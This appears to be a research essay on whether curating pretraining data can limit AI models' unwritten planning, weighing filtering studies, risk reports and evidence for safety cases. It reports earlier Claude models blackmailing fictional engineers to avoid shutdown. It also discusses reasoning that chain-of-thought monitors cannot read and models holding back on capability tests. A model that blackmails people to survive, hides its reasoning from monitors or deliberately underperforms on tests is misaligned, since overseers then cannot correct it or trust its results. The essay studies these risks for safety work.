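Models are also getting better at solving problems without putting their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

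### How much current arguments depend on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. Its section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful work unnoticed. The others concern the models' motives, the company's safeguards and the quality of the analysis.

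Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. If a model did have it, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends a good deal on the models' good character and limited ability. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

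*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the view of METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing.

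A safety case that relies on a model's limited ability becomes weaker with each new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A method that kept a dangerous ability low while the rest of the model improved would be valuable. Data filtering comes close to doing that for some kinds of factual knowledge.

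### What filtering has achieved for specific knowledge

Three experiments removed text on a dangerous subject, or a harmless stand-in for one, before pretraining. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every document with a small language model fine-tuned to recognise such material. They replaced documents that scored above a threshold with others, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples.

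*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out knowledge related to biological threats with a method that takes less computation. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining set and 9% of the data for a final training phase. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept about half of them. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

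Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of the neighbouring subject of biology. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but received no training signal for predicting them, and in the other, a placeholder also hid the tokens.

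| | Chen and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | "medium" (size undisclosed) | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Score on the target subject | 33.7% fell to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | about chance when the model had to judge each answer separately | about chance on two medical examinations |
| Other abilities | no significant loss | no loss found on unrelated subjects | slight loss in biology |
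| Relearning | not tested | resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning | took 13 times as many tokens as after a leading unlearning method |

Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model knew little, so the test left little room for a larger effect. Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on synthetic documents and badly on a real corpus. The classifier that ranked first on synthetic documents slightly raised the harmful score when they added it to the filter as a second check.

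Rathi and Radford expressed the loss of ability as a waste of computation:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown is C/C₀(L), where C is the computation spent on the filtered model, L is its prediction loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with hidden tokens. It also grew with model size across the tested range of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Hiding tokens prevents the model from being trained on the predictions that this loss measures, so the examination scores are the fairer test. Those scores fell too, to about chance level.

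Filtering is attractive for an inability argument because filtered models resist relearning what was removed. Training a finished model to refuse or forget usually leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a short round of fine-tuning brings it back. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid a leading safeguard of this type, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. They argue that if many attempts to restore an ability fail, this is evidence that the ability is absent and not merely hidden.

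That resistance has limits. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is a small amount in absolute terms. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time, because the specialist documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models still did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. This failure is the more important one here, because filtering had removed facts but left intact the ability to work with them.

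O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits knowledge because precise facts come from a small part of a corpus. They contrast this with propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text, which filtering has not reliably suppressed. Planning fits neither description. It is an ability, but no small set of documents states it. For the success with facts to carry over, four things would have to be true:

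- developers can identify the texts that teach planning
- the rest of the corpus does not teach it as well
- removing the texts costs little
- later training does not restore the ability

### Finding texts that teach planning

Planning has no vocabulary of its own, so a filter for it can't start from a list of words, as a filter for biological threats can. Looking ahead may help a reader of an import line, a proof by cases or a murder mystery, for example, but these texts share almost no terms.

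Researchers have tried to identify reasoning texts by their form. For example, Zhao and colleagues' classifier for "cognitive scaffolds" selects mathematics that looks like code. If used to filter training data, it would remove indented derivations and leave unindented ones. Nobody knows whether the texts it selects affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Tracing an ability to its sources in the training data is a better approach in principle. Rathi and Radford admit that their filter selects tokens for being about medicine rather than for making a model good at it, and they propose selecting data by its measured influence instead. That would be hard, because in Ruis and colleagues' study the same kinds of page both helped and hindered short calculations. For planning, the method would also need something to trace, such as a set of answers that depend on unwritten plans.

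Labelling errors would make a filter for planning data much less effective. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in the error rate had this effect when they deliberately corrupted some of their labels. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks remotely relevant, and in their tests large models recovered most of the wanted abilities from the remaining data. This works for a subject like medicine, but if most text teaches a little planning, there is no clear cutoff for what to remove.

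Synthetic data is the one clear exception, because developers made it and know where it is. They can decide not to use stack sequences, lists of chained questions with immediate answers, or training that compresses written reasoning into fewer tokens. These also have the best evidence of an effect on reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out, at least in small models.

### What the rest of the corpus teaches

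Even if a developer could remove all code from the training data, the remaining text may still teach planning. It would include sentences in which "a" or "an" depends on the next noun, rhyming verse, and word problems followed by their solutions. Small models trained on arithmetic problems in plain English have learned to select the necessary steps of a solution, and small models with only some code in their training data have learned to track objects through a story.

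A model can also learn a skill from the small amount of relevant data that remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Planning should be even harder to keep out, because text in every genre sometimes involves it.

Facts stored in the weights are a partial exception. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, models almost never combined two facts about a person unless the pretraining text had already combined facts about that person. A developer could in theory keep certain facts from ever appearing together in the pretraining data. But this would limit reasoning only about those facts, and only when they are not in the prompt. An agent that can search the web or open a file will often have them in its prompt.

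### The price of removing code

The filters for dangerous biology removed up to 9% of the documents without measurable harm to other abilities. Code makes up a similar share of some open corpora, but removing it is harder to justify commercially because customers want the abilities it teaches. Reflection's decision to give code more than a third of Beam's corpus suggests how highly a developer may value programming ability. Programming scores rise steadily with the share of code, so even a moderate cut would lower them, and a company that made the cut alone would give its competitors an advantage.

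Removing bare programs from the training data might also do little for safety. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it could ruin a model's programming ability while leaving its written reasoning as strong as before. The effect on unwritten planning is unknown, so a developer would be giving up a valuable product for a safety benefit that nobody has measured.

Developers lose much less by omitting synthetic data. Meta's test model, for example, repaired software just as well without execution traces. Traces mostly support written reasoning, so omitting them is not a good way to limit internal planning, but the result shows that developers can omit some formal data without much commercial loss. It would be useful to know whether the same is true of data that trains a model to answer chained questions immediately.

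### Whether later training would restore the ability

A developer who filters pretraining text can apply the same filter to the documents in later stages, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But in reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts. It can discover by trial and error that looking ahead earns a better score, though it is unlikely to discover the properties of a virus that way. Filtering documents cannot remove that lesson. The developer would have to remove the tasks that reward looking ahead, which include most of what agents are built to do.

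The amounts of data also differ greatly. The filtered biology models withstood fine-tuning on 0.3 billion tokens, whereas a Llama model closed most of its gap in written mathematics with 220 billion tokens of mid-training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover filtered knowledge. They count it as an advantage that a developer could restore the missing subject fairly efficiently for trusted users.

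Unwritten reasoning may be harder to restore than this suggests, judging by the failure of stack practice late in training in small models. That failure is the most encouraging evidence for curation. But production models, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2, keep improving at unwritten reasoning under full modern training, and Lindsey's update does not attribute the improvement to any particular stage. Until developers know which stage is responsible, a limit imposed in the first stage gives only weak support to the third row of the outline.

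### Changing the format or adding data

A developer could change how the text presents its steps instead of removing the text. Most of the known effects of order and format increase a model's ability to chain steps without writing them out. Examples include training on short chains before long ones, training on stack tasks before language, and adding a second format that shows each fact in another position. A developer who wants less of this ability can avoid these methods.

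Karmim and colleagues' results suggest a more active approach, in which a developer could rewrite solutions and code explanations to state each intermediate result. Their models learned to combine facts silently from sentences that left out the intermediate person, but not from sentences that named that person. Apparently, a model doesn't need to learn to skip steps when its training text spells out every one. Rewriting the text would cost little and would probably help with written reasoning. However, the rest of the corpus would still contain text with missing steps, and no one has tested whether training on a mixture of both kinds of text reduces the ability to combine facts silently.

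One attempt to suppress an ability by adding training data has already failed. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of their biology documents, some subtly wrong and others absurd, and mixed them into the final training phase. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess well in a multiple-choice test. Training a model on flawed plans to suppress its planning ability would risk giving it more practice at planning.

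Filtering out the facts that a harmful plan would use looks more practical than filtering out planning itself. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage effectively. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion about material on how developers test and monitor models. Such papers have a distinctive vocabulary and make up a tiny share of a corpus, and in both respects they are much closer to biology text than to text that teaches planning. Neither team has tested the idea, and like other knowledge filters, it is less effective when a model can look up what was removed.

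### Shaping what a model is inclined to do

Training data can also influence a model's dispositions, so a safety case can make a different claim, that the model *would not* carry out a harmful plan even if it could make one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of this approach. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that safety training had hardly covered agents with tools, so in such scenarios the model reverted to expectations about AI behavior learned in pretraining, many of them presumably from science fiction.

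Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers explained the values behind the decision, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a *user* with an ethical dilemma worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, presumably because the conversations were less like the tests and so could not teach the model just to pass them.

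In the part closest to pretraining, the researchers trained a base model on documents instead of conversations before the usual fine-tuning. They generated the documents, which were texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act) and stories about AIs that behave well. The largest and best set of documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind persisted through reinforcement learning.

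This result is impressive for text that never mentions the test scenario, and it fits the view that dispositions respond better to added data than to filtering. It has two weaknesses as support for a safety case. First, a model that still resorts to blackmail in 19% of trials is clearly capable of it, and other training had to bring the rate down to zero. Second, the effect may not generalize far. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same thing in their first attempt, where training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the separate assessment. Their better datasets generalized further, but the evidence comes from tests that researchers thought of, and long-range planning is a worry partly because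 it could lead to situations that nobody anticipated.

### Training records and direct tests as evidence

Even if curation cannot limit planning, a record of the training data might help to document it. The record exists before the model does, the model's behavior during a test cannot change it, and an outsider with access can check it. It would show, for example, whether a developer had trained the model to compress its reasoning.

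How much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | unable) / P(evidence | able)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer sees a 50% chance that a model is unable to chain six steps silently. The developer produces a record showing a low share of code in the training data. If 50% of unable models and 40% of able ones have such a record, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and the reviewer's confidence that the model is unable rises to 56%. Now suppose instead that the reviewer starts again from 50% and learns that the model fails the proxy tasks after fine-tuning. If 95% of unable models and 10% of able ones would fail, the likelihood ratio is 9.5 and confidence rises to 90%.

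The first ratio is close to 1 because researchers know so little about how data affects unwritten planning. A table of percentages would not have shown that Gemma-3 27B uses the line break to plan its rhymes while Llama 3 70B hardly does, or that a brief stack warm-up helps small models chain facts.

The weak point of direct tests is the assumption that fine-tuning brings out what a model can do. If half of the models that have the ability would still fail, because the fine-tuning was poor or because they held back, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.9 and confidence that the ability is missing reaches only 66%. A record of the training data could then be more useful than its own small ratio suggests, because it could show whether the model had been trained on anything like the proxy tasks, and so whether a failure is surprising. A developer could also compare how much fine-tuning it takes to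 teach the task to this model and to one deliberately trained on chained data. A large difference would be better evidence of a missing ability than a single failed test.

Records of training data are useful in a safety case only if reviewers can see them. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's November review, but not for the October one. A safety argument based on training data would need at least that kind of access, because reviewers would have to examine the synthetic datasets and reinforcement-learning tasks as well as the proportion of data from each source.

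### Weighing curation as a safety measure

Curating training data could support a safety case even if the model can still plan. Filtering costs little, has kept working under attacks that defeated other safeguards, and became more effective as models grew in the one study that varied scale. The data most likely to teach a model to chain reasoning steps without writing them out is synthetic and under the developer's control. If this ability is hard to learn late in training, leaving that data out from the start could leave the model able to chain one or two fewer steps, at almost no commercial cost. That difference could matter in an argument like the one about sabotage, which depends entirely on a threshold.

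The argument against limiting planning ability by filtering data is currently stronger, mainly because removing a large amount of text would lower the limit only slightly. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, each additional silent step required about ten times as many training questions. If real corpora behaved similarly, a developer would have to remove about 90% of the relevant text to lower the limit by one step and 99% to lower it by two. Filters can remove that much virology text, where the relevant documents share a vocabulary, but nobody yet knows which documents are relevant to planning. A single architectural change, such as running the same layers twice, could also add more sequential computation than the filter removed.

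A low share of code in the training data is easy to report and sounds like a limit on reasoning, so it could persuade readers of a safety case far more than the evidence justifies. A developer today can defend a more modest entry that combines a statement that no stage of training rewarded the model for hiding or compressing its reasoning steps with the results of strong attempts to make it reason without writing those steps down.
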